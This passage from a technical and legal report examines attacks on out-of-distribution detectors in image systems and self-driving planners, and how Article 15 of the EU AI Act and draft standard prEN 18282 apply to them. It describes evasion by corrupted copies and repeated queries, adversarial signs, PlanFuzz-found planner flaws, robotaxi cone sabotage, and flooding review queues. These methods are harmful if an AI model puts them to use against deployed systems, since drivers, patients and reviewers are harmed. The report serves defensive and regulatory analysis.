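Most of the attacks described so far need the network's weights, which people outside the company running the system rarely have. Researchers have also tested attacks that need less access, including some in which the attacker can only change what is in front of a camera, but they have rarely tested them on a detector in a working product. Public accounts of the best-known incidents in deployed systems do not mention an OOD detector.

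### Seventy-five corrupted copies

The ATOM experiments included an attack that needs no gradients. For each out-of-distribution image, Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted copies, using 15 common kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They kept the copy that the detector scored as most in-distribution. An attacker who can't see the scores could succeed on the same images by submitting the copies one by one until one passes, because at a fixed threshold the copy they kept passes if any copy does.

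The table gives the share of novel images that each detector accepted, averaged over six datasets. The threshold accepts 95% of unaltered familiar images, so these figures measure only evasion.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: no attack | best of 75 copies | white-box, 8/255 | CIFAR-100: no attack | best of 75 copies | white-box, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
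| Mahalanobis | 27.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 42.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 50.9% | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 93.2% | 38.7% |

The attacker with less knowledge did better against ATOM, by a very large margin on CIFAR-100. The likely reason is that ATOM and ACET trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, whereas severe blur or fog changes many values by much more. Hiding a detector's weights therefore protects it very little if the attacker can make large changes.

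An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. ATOM accepted 1.7% of unaltered novel images from CIFAR-10's test collections, but with 75 copies of each image, at least one passed 25.3% of the time, about fifteen times as often. If each copy had an independent 1.7% chance of passing, at least one would pass 72% of the time, so copies of the same image must tend to pass or fail together. An operator can limit this kind of attack without changing the detector by restricting how often one user may try.

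Adversarial training contributed little to ATOM's resistance to corruption. A version trained on the same carefully chosen outliers, but never on attacked ones, did about as well on the corrupted images. Combining corruption with a white-box attack raised ATOM's acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 to 38.9% and ACET's to 96.9%.

### Borrowed patterns and random search

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested transfer attacks between ATD and HALO, in which patterns crafted on one are tried on the other. They also ran a version of Square Attack for 1,000 rounds. This attack tries random changes and keeps only those that move the output's entropy in the direction the attacker wants, so it needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

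These are HALO's AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a budget of 8/255:

| Novel images | Inputs altered | White-box attack | Patterns from ATD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (85.7% without attack) | Familiar | 66.0% | 78.3% | 77.4% |
| | Novel | 67.9% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| | Both | 45.5% | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| House numbers (95.0% without attack) | Familiar | 78.6% | 90.6% | 88.9% |
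| | Novel | 81.7% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| | Both | 57.5% | 83.5% | 80.8% |

The two black-box attacks caused between 27% and 43% of the drop that the white-box attack, PGD, caused. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran them mainly to check whether HALO's gradients mislead PGD. If the gradients were misleading, an attack that doesn't use them might have done more damage than PGD, but neither black-box attack did. This makes HALO's white-box results more believable.

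The tests are a weaker guide to what an outsider could achieve, because the substitute was unusually similar to the target. HALO and ATD both build on the HAT training method and were trained on the same in-distribution images. However, both are hardened against attack, and ordinary networks may be easier targets, as Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack suggests.

The two detectors also differed when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. When the novel images were altered house numbers, borrowed patterns lowered HALO's AUROC from 83.6% to 78.4% and ATD's from 78.2% to 68.3%. The gap was narrower when the novel images came from CIFAR-10, but neither detector was much use there even without an attack.

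Black-box attacks on ROSS, the smoothing method, worked reliably only with changes much larger than 8/255, but Stoica and colleagues don't name the attacks or give the number of queries, so this is weak evidence that ROSS resists them. Such resistance may also matter little in practice. Developers attach ROSS to a finished network, and Stoica and colleagues used networks from a public benchmark. An attacker who knows which public network a company has chosen can download it, run the white-box attack on their own computer and submit only the finished image.

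### A moderation service and printed signs

Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content moderation service, which takes an image and returns confidence scores for five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. They started with 30 harmless images, ten each of handwritten digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the service initially rated as safe. They queried the service repeatedly and altered the images until it put them in each of the four objectionable classes. This took about 3,000 queries on average, and the service's mean confidence in the false class was 0.7.

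The experiment was meant to show how an attacker could waste moderators' time. Someone with many fake accounts could upload harmless pictures that the service flags, forcing people to look at each one. The experiment did not go that far, since no moderator reviewed the images. The review queue in the earlier example had room for 100 extra cases a day. At 3,000 queries per image, filling that room would take 300,000 queries a day, which an operator could easily notice. Reusing the same altered image would take fewer queries, but the copies would be easier to filter out.

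Sehwag and colleagues don't mention an OOD detector in Clarifai's service, so the attack is evidence about a classifier. A detector might have made the flooding easier. Digits and random noise are presumably unlike the photographs a moderation service mostly handles, so a detector that sent novel inputs to human review could have sent these to the moderators even if the attacker hadn't altered them. A detector would help only if it handled such inputs with less human work, for example by refusing them automatically.

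In a second demonstration, Sehwag and colleagues printed and photographed signs to attack a traffic-sign classifier with 98.5% test accuracy. They made one set of signs by subtly altering logos and another by drawing freely within a fixed outline. Because a camera changes a sign's brightness, size and angle, the patterns had to work across many variations. The classifier labeled the freely drawn signs as the intended traffic sign 95.2% of the time.

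This test had no OOD detector either. The classifier was highly confident in its wrong answers, so a detector based on confidence would probably have accepted many of the signs, but one based on features might not have. The freely drawn signs could be changed by any amount within their outline, so the 95.2% is not comparable with results from attacks whose changes were limited to 8/255.

### Ordinary objects that stop a driving planner

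An attacker with no access to a self-driving car's software can still place objects beside the road. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for ordinary objects that make such a car stop without good reason. They targeted the behavioural planner, which decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes after other parts of the software have identified what is around the car. They expected developers to make planners as cautious as possible, because a single fatal crash can ruin a company, and they expected attackers to be able to exploit that caution.

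Blocking the road didn't count. The attacker could leave cardboard boxes or parked bicycles off the road, drive another vehicle or walk along the pavement, always within traffic rules. Wan and colleagues then wrote down planning invariants, which are conditions under which a sensible planner should carry on. For example, a car shouldn't stop if every box is clear of its path. Their tool, PlanFuzz, looks for violations in simulation:

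1. Place objects in a driving scene so that they satisfy the invariant.
2. Run the planner and measure how close its code came to giving up the decision it should have kept.
3. Vary the most promising placements, without breaking the invariant.
4. Repeat until the planner gives up the decision, which reveals a vulnerability.

One of the flaws was in Apollo, an open-source driving system. Its planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide. Suppose a lane is 2.8 metres wide and a box stands 5 centimetres outside it on each side. Each margin reaches 35 centimetres into the lane, which leaves 2.1 metres. The planner stops the car, although the 2.9-metre gap between the boxes is 79 centimetres wider than the car.

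Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, starting from almost 12,000 simulated scenes. All three were vulnerable. PlanFuzz found nine previously unreported flaws, and a manual check found no false alarms. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. In case studies with simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles, boxes or bicycles off the road permanently stopped the car on an empty road or in front of an empty intersection. In another case, a car following the self-driving car made the planner give up a necessary lane change.

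The planners had no OOD detector and followed hand-written rules about objects that the rest of the system had recognised, so the results don't measure how easily someone could lower a detector's score with a cardboard box. They do show that an attacker can trigger cautious behaviour without digitally altering any images. The search required the planner's code, but an attacker needs only the boxes to carry out the attack. Once someone finds a faulty rule, a developer can correct it, which is harder to do with a learned score.

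A remote operator doesn't always solve the problem. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew had to come. The trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected the planner was at fault, but found no official explanation.

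### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The group opposed the expansion of two driverless taxi services, Waymo and Cruise. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group published a video of the method. On the evening of July 8, a Mission Local reporter watched four members set out on their fourth outing in a week. They targeted three cars that night.

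An organiser told a radio reporter that the group liked the image of such an expensive car "being disabled by a common traffic cone" (transcript, Connecticut Public, 2023). Waymo called the tactic vandalism. One of the group's posts, reproduced in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, describes trapping drivers by stalling two Cruise cars at opposite ends of a block.

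KQED asked both companies why a cone stops the cars, and neither replied. The cone may have covered a sensor, or the software may have treated it as an obstacle. An OOD detector may also have flagged the view as unfamiliar, but no public evidence supports this. Even if one did, stopping was arguably the right response, since a car with an object on its hood is in an abnormal situation and the cone changes the input far more than any perturbation budget used in experiments would allow.

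The campaign is still good evidence about motives. Barreno and colleagues expected attackers to prefer easier ways of denying service. Using a cone is one of them, and the activists had a reason to do it. But the method needs a person at every car. KQED reported that Cruise was running 300 cars at night and Waymo about 100 at a time, so three cars in an evening was less than 1% of the total. A digital pattern that worked on every car would not have this limit.

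*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a man in Denver has been pulling up in front of Waymo cars, boxing them in with cones and throwing eggs at them. He egged the cars seven times in October 2026, and Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage. Tangermann says the cones work because they mark areas that the cars must not enter and because they block the cars' cameras. Neither explanation involves an OOD detector, and the man's own car would have stopped the Waymos even without the cones.

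### The power cut of December 2025

A clearer example of an overloaded fallback involved no attacker. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

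The cars handled the blackout fairly well at first, but according to The Voice of San Francisco, the number of requests grew as it lasted into the evening and more cars reached dark intersections. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, though this figure may count stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

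The backlog also affected people trying to clear the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. In January 2026, its representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

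Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The public evidence seems to support him, since each car that stopped to request confirmation was working as Waymo had designed it. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had less reason to worry about thousands of requests at once.

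Capacity planning tends to rely on requests being spread out. The earlier review-queue example assumed that routine rejections are independent, so their daily total varies little. In a power cut they aren't independent, because every car in the area meets the same problem within hours. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the company studies demand and adds remote assistance to match. That should work for gradual growth and daily peaks, but it evidently wasn't enough on December 20.

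Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if each request goes to a remote worker as a separate case. A queue model that assumes every review takes the same effort and solves one problem would therefore underestimate the delays.

Waymo doesn't mention an OOD detector in its account. The requests may have come from a learned measure of uncertainty, a fixed rule about dark traffic signals, or both, so the incident isn't evidence that such a detector failed or could be fooled. It shows what happens when a cautious system requests human help faster than people can give it, whatever prompts the requests.

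Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This is better than making them less cautious everywhere, which would be like lowering a detector's threshold for all inputs. A car that can attribute a dark signal to a power cut can skip a request for help it would otherwise have made. An attacker could also exploit this by faking an outage, which might make the cars ask for help less often.

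An attacker would find it hard to reproduce a citywide blackout, but similar surges in requests can happen by accident. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. Without such figures, outsiders can't work out how many extra requests would overload the system.

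### Flooding analysts with alerts

In computer security, people have built tools to overload detection systems. In 2001 a program called Stick generated network packets that matched the published rules of Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system. Each matching packet could set off an alarm, and a real break-in would be hard to find among the false alarms. A similar tool, Snot, also used Snort's rules. Snort's developers responded by adding a way to ignore packets that didn't belong to an established connection.

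Snort flagged traffic that matched known attack patterns, which is nearly the opposite of what an OOD detector does. But its rules were public, as are the formulas for most OOD scores, so an attacker could work out in advance what would cause an alarm. As a defence, a lightweight automatic check removed many false alarms before they reached an analyst. An image system might similarly take a second photograph before sending a case for human review.

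MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has an entry for spamming a system with chaff data. The attacker sends inputs that raise the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing them. The entry covers triggering attacks on OOD detectors as well as many simpler attacks. It doesn't by itself show how often anyone uses the technique.

### Why incidents reveal triggering more readily than evasion

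None of these incidents is a documented case of an attacker evading or triggering a deployed OOD detector, because no public account establishes that such a detector was involved. The evidence that attackers can do either still comes from experiments.

The lack of an evasion case here is weak evidence that evasion is rare. A triggering attack on a car leaves a stopped vehicle that anyone can photograph, but when an evasion attack works, the system treats the input as familiar, and any harm looks like an ordinary classifier mistake. If a car brakes for a mailbox, for example, a witness can't tell whether someone altered the mailbox, the detector missed it by chance, or the car had no detector.

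To tell these apart, an investigator would need the original image, the detector's score and the threshold in use at the time. They could then remove or vary the suspected pattern and see whether the score fell. If the same mailbox scored low without the pattern, that would be strong evidence that the pattern caused the detector to accept the image, but not that anyone had put the pattern there on purpose.

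## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must show that a system meets this and other requirements before they sell it or put it into service. The article doesn't mention OOD detectors, so providers and regulators have to work out from its general wording how it applies to these detectors. Courts have not been able to settle this because the article doesn't apply to any system before December 2027.

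### Which systems the article covers, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the management of road traffic. Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party assessment.

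The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Article 15 without changing its wording. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Even in August 2028, Article 15 won't apply directly to all regulated products. Products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet it directly. Section B covers road vehicles, farm vehicles, railways, marine equipment and civil aviation, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the Act applies to Section B products except the classification rule, some provisions on real-world testing and the articles that amend other laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus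 enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives aviation equipment as an example of a product with the August 2028 date, but Article 15 will not apply to that equipment directly.

| System with an OOD detector | Place in the Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that screens job applications | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Sign reader that a road authority uses as a safety component in managing traffic | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
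| Scan reader that is a medical device | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits it |
| Safety component of an industrial machine | Annex I, Section B | No, but similar machinery rules are due by 2 August 2028 |
| Sign reader built into a car | Annex I, Section B | No, vehicle law governs it |

Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to the traffic-sign reader in a car, but vehicle law can still impose similar requirements. Articles 107 and 109 of the EU AI Act amend two EU regulations on vehicle approval to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. These amendments have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no deadline for the detailed rules.

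The Commission can limit how Article 15 applies to medical devices and other Section A products where the law covering those products already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An OOD detector that keeps a medical device from acting on unfamiliar scans seems to qualify on both grounds. The new rules exempt components that are only quality-control features, but a provider would find it hard to argue that such a detector is one.

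A provider that sold the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without meeting Article 15 until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage some improvements, because replacing a weak detector with an adversarially trained one might count as a significant change and make the system subject to all the high-risk rules.

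### A safeguard under one paragraph and a target under another

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". For example, a detector can activate a simpler backup classifier or a safe stop. Because the wording is permissive, providers can also achieve robustness without a detector.

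Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". It lists attacks that a provider's technical measures must address where appropriate, including manipulated training data, adversarial examples and model evasion. The detector is a possible target under this paragraph, because an attacker who controls it also controls whether the fallback operates.

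Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes of failure and Article 15(5) as covering intentional ones. On this reading, it is a robustness problem if a detector accepts a mailbox by chance, but a cybersecurity problem if it does so because someone added an adversarial pattern. After an accident, investigators often can't tell which of these happened, so a provider would be wise to collect evidence on both.

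The two paragraphs also set different standards, as Nolte and colleagues point out. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" to attacks. The second standard can't be absolute for OOD detectors, though it might seem so if read literally. No detector can resist both evasion and triggering when a familiar and a novel input lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other. The next sentence of Article 15(5) also supports a relative reading, because it asks for technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

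Article 15(4) also requires providers of detectors that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that adds accepted inputs to its reference set creates such a feedback loop, because wrongly accepting one input makes it more likely to accept similar ones. The loop becomes a cybersecurity issue if an attacker submits such inputs deliberately.

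Article 15 applies to the whole system, but most researchers test a single model. Nolte and colleagues discuss assessing a system component by component. For a system with a fallback, a provider would also have to test the components together. In Montreuil and colleagues' experiments, a system whose router had been hardened against attack was still less accurate under attack than the main model alone. Testing only the router would not have shown this.

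### Evasion fits the list

The list in Article 15(5) includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. An altered mailbox that a detector accepts fits this description well, because someone designed the input and the detector is the component meant to reject unfamiliar objects.

The general duty covers the attack on the mailbox image even if the detector isn't part of the "AI model" mentioned in the same paragraph, because the attack alters the system's output. The system would have sent the unaltered mailbox to the fallback, but the attack makes it output "stop sign". A provider might object that only the classifier is the "AI model", and that the attacker didn't cause its mistake because it would have called the unaltered mailbox a stop sign too. This objection is weak for scores such as MSP and energy, which are computed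 from the classifier's own logits, since the attack works by changing those logits. It is slightly stronger if the detector is a separate program.

The Act sets no limit on how large a change to an input can be and still count as an "adversarial example" or "model evasion". A sticker that covers a third of a mailbox could therefore qualify, and so could a change of one brightness level. But if someone paints the mailbox to look exactly like a stop sign, a person would make the same mistake, so it is doubtful that the attacker has exploited a vulnerability of the system.

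### Triggering is harder to place

Suppose an attacker alters a hospital scan so that the detector rejects it and a doctor has to read it. The provider could argue that the model has made no mistake, because the classifier may still have the right diagnosis and the system has only referred the scan to a doctor. In Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, for example, every correct prediction stayed correct. The provider could add that a manipulated scan is no longer a familiar input, so the detector correctly rejected it and a regulator should not penalise this caution.

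The opposing argument is that the detector's task is to tell familiar inputs from novel ones. If a scan with an invisible change is still an ordinary scan, as it is under Chen and colleagues' definition, then the detector makes a mistake when it rejects that scan. The Act doesn't require a mistake to be dangerous or to involve a wrong label. This argument is strongest when the score comes from the classifier, because the attack has then changed the numbers that also determine the classifier's diagnosis.

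The list ends with "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues criticise as vague. Oversensitivity to tiny pixel changes could be such a flaw, so the list might cover attacks that trigger the detector even if a needless rejection isn't a "mistake".

Much of this may not matter, because Article 15's list of attacks isn't exhaustive. Technical measures must "include" responses to the named attacks where appropriate, but the general duty covers any attempt to alter outputs or performance. A triggering attack changes the output from a diagnosis to a request for review. It can also reduce performance, which Article 3 defines as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A hospital that buys a scan reader to shorten waiting times gains little if most scans still go to doctors for review. Nolte and colleagues include denial of service in their analysis, which is the familiar category in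 computer security closest to a triggering attack.

The general duty covers only attacks that exploit "system vulnerabilities". A detector that rejects a scan because of a change no doctor could see has a vulnerability in any ordinary sense of the word. A robotaxi that stops because someone has put a traffic cone on its hood arguably does not, since stopping is a reasonable response to an object on the car.

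Flooding a system with novel inputs is the hardest case. An attacker might upload thousands of holiday photographs to the scan reader. The detector would correctly reject every one, and the only weakness would be the small number of reviewers. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", so on a literal reading the reviewers aren't part of it, and a staff shortage isn't a system vulnerability. Article 15(4) fits better because it requires organisational as well as technical measures, while Article 15(5) refers only to technical solutions. But the flood is deliberate, which under Nolte and colleagues' division places it in Article 15(5).

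On balance, triggering with small, designed changes probably falls under the general duty in Article 15(5), and a regulator could plausibly place it on the list as well. The list matters because it comes with five kinds of measure. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks on it. For the scan reader, these might be:

- adversarial training with altered familiar scans (prevent)
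- an alarm for unusual jumps in the rejection rate (detect)
- a request for the original file before a doctor reads the scan (respond)
- a correction to the detector once its developers have found the pattern (resolve)
- a limit on how many rejected scans one source can add to the queue (control)

If a provider also used an alarm to reject every scan that looks tampered with, an attacker could fill the queue with visibly tampered scans.

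### Who counts as an unauthorised third party

Article 15(5) protects against "unauthorised third parties", a term the Act doesn't define. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network and edits scans clearly counts as one. Whether people who use a system in the normal way can also count depends on what "unauthorised" describes.

"Unauthorised" makes more sense as a description of the interference than of a person without access. Attackers of public-facing systems nearly always have ordinary access, so the paragraph would exclude the most likely attacks if it covered only people without access. For example, a job applicant who hides an adversarial pattern in a CV has permission to upload the file but not to manipulate the screening software. The paragraph covers this applicant only if "unauthorised" describes the interference.

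Recital 76 of the EU AI Act supports the same reading, because it describes cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties" and doesn't mention authorisation. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but can't create a duty by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes Article 15 as requiring robustness against users as well as third parties who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards.

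Bystanders never had authorisation. Someone who sticks a pattern on a mailbox to deceive passing sign readers seems to be an unauthorised third party under either reading, even though they never touch the system. A child who draws on the same mailbox isn't trying to alter anything, so any effect on the detector is an environmental fault under Article 15(4). A security researcher who tests a public system without permission is unauthorised but not malicious. The article's own wording should prevail in that case, and the provider ought to fix any vulnerability the researcher finds anyway.

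Article 15 covers insiders less clearly. A hospital employee who triggers the detector to slow down colleagues works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so the term "third party" fits them poorly. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as excluding deliberate acts, so it would not cover this attack. Article 9 partly fills the gap by requiring providers to consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

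### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

The word "appropriate" limits Article 15 in three places. The level of robustness and cybersecurity must be appropriate, the technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and measures against the listed attacks are necessary only "where appropriate". The last of these limits only the choice of measures, so a provider who shows that a tamper alarm would do more harm than good can leave it out, but the system must still be resilient.

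The Act does not currently specify which perturbation budget to test, whether to assume the attacker knows the weights, or how many altered mailboxes a detector may accept. These choices can decide the result, since the same detector may look secure at a budget of 1/255 and worthless at 8/255. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist where providers state which indicators they used to assess cybersecurity and which thresholds on those indicators show an appropriate level, but it also leaves the answers to them. A provider could therefore choose a test that its detector passes and call the result appropriate.

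*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions as "insufficiently specified", and says it is highly uncertain how much detail the coming standards will add. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't name cybersecurity, so providers can't count on an official benchmark for attacks.

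Article 8 narrows the choice somewhat, because compliance must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art for OOD detectors is weak, and even the best hardened detectors often fail under white-box attack on varied photographs. Using the best available detector doesn't ensure compliance, because Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be acceptable. If the detector still accepts half of the altered inputs in a dangerous application, the provider may have to add a sensor, narrow the system's use or stop relying on the detector.

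*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's idea of risk with proportionality and with the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a safety measure's drawbacks can justify leaving it out, but mainly when they are far out of proportion to the safety gained. A hospital supplier would struggle to justify not limiting uploads per user, because a limit costs almost nothing and makes flooding much harder. It could more easily justify rejecting a form of adversarial training that made the classifier wrong on an extra 10% of ordinary scans.

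### Risk management, instructions and human oversight

Nolte and colleagues link Article 15 to other requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8, 9, 13 and 26. A system that sends rejected inputs to people also depends on Article 14.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the whole life of the product. Providers must test against metrics and pass marks that they set beforehand, which for a detector rules out choosing the budget after seeing the results. They must also consider how measures taken for different requirements interact, including the trade-off between resisting evasion and resisting triggering when they choose a detector's threshold.

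Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with any known circumstances that could lower it. The statement "The detector rejects 95% of unfamiliar scans" would be incomplete if the provider knew that the rate fell to 20% under attack. Attackers may also read the instructions, because providers of most Annex III systems must enter them in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration. But a provider can give the rate under attack without revealing the detector's threshold or scoring formula.

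Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A triggering attack can weaken this oversight indirectly. If a doctor's queue doubles and nearly all the rejected scans turn out to be ordinary, the doctor may start approving the classifier's suggestions without looking closely. A novel scan could then get through even though the detector had flagged it.

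The provider and the deployer share responsibility for the queue. The provider knows how often the detector rejects inputs, with and without an attack, while the deployer knows how many reviewers are on duty. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act sets no staffing level. The deployer can't work out how many reviewers it needs unless the provider publishes a rejection rate under attack.

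### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Some providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including most connected devices and software. Under a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act.

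This route covers only part of Article 15. Under Recital 77, it is "without prejudice" to the requirements on robustness and accuracy, so a provider who takes it must still show under Article 15(4) that the detector handles unfamiliar inputs that arrive by chance, and that the backup works.

Complying through the Cyber Resilience Act saves paperwork, but it seems unlikely to replace testing the detector against attacks. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements only to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. A declaration that dealt with passwords, encryption and software updates but ignored adversarial examples would not cover that part of Article 15(5).

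For triggering attacks, the Cyber Resilience Act may be clearer than Article 15. Its essential requirements include protecting the availability of a product's essential functions and resisting denial-of-service attacks. A provider who relies on it would therefore find it harder to argue that needless rejections are not covered. But the law as adopted in 2024 excludes medical devices and motor vehicles that are subject to their own EU regulations, so it would not apply to the hospital scan reader or a car's sign reader.

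### The draft standard prEN 18282

European standards usually supply the technical detail that EU product laws leave out. Their use is voluntary, but if a provider follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to comply. The relevant standard for Article 15(5) is the draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It covers organisational and technical measures against the attacks listed in the article, but not conventional IT security, which other standards cover.

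The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It has separate clauses on choosing relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Published tests of OOD detectors are hard to compare because they differ in these choices, so detailed rules on them would remove much of the vagueness.

The draft's definitions are also relevant to the dispute about triggering. Article 15(5) refers to mistakes of the AI *model*, but the draft defines an adversarial example by its effect on the AI *system*, as an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". An altered stop sign that a sign reader needlessly rejects fits this definition well, whether or not the classifier read it correctly. An altered mailbox fits less well, because a mailbox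 isn't a typical or expected input for a sign reader.

The draft defines model evasion as an attack that can "alter correct behaviour" of a system on particular inputs. This covers an attack that makes a detector accept a mailbox it should reject. The draft also counts a loss of availability as a cybersecurity incident. If these definitions stay in the final standard, providers who use it will find it difficult to leave out attacks that either evade or trigger the detector. The definitions would still not bind a court that had to interpret the Act itself.

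The draft allows a provider to use another measure if a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a certain kind of system, as long as the provider justifies that measure in the technical documentation. A provider might argue, for example, that no detector withstands an attack on varied photographs and that a second sensor offers better protection. The draft also says that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, which supports reading "resilient" as a relative requirement, not an absolute one.

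prEN 18282 is still a draft. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies collect comments, began on 7 May 2026, and publication is expected on 12 January 2027. In Germany, DIN (2026) published the draft on 15 May and took comments until 15 July. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists 14 July as the close of the Lithuanian enquiry and a formal vote as a later stage.

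That vote may not take place. An exceptional procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a draft skip it after a positive enquiry, and the committee then deals with comments in the next version. A flaw pointed out in July 2026, such as a definition that fits one attack better than the other, could therefore remain in the first published standard. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

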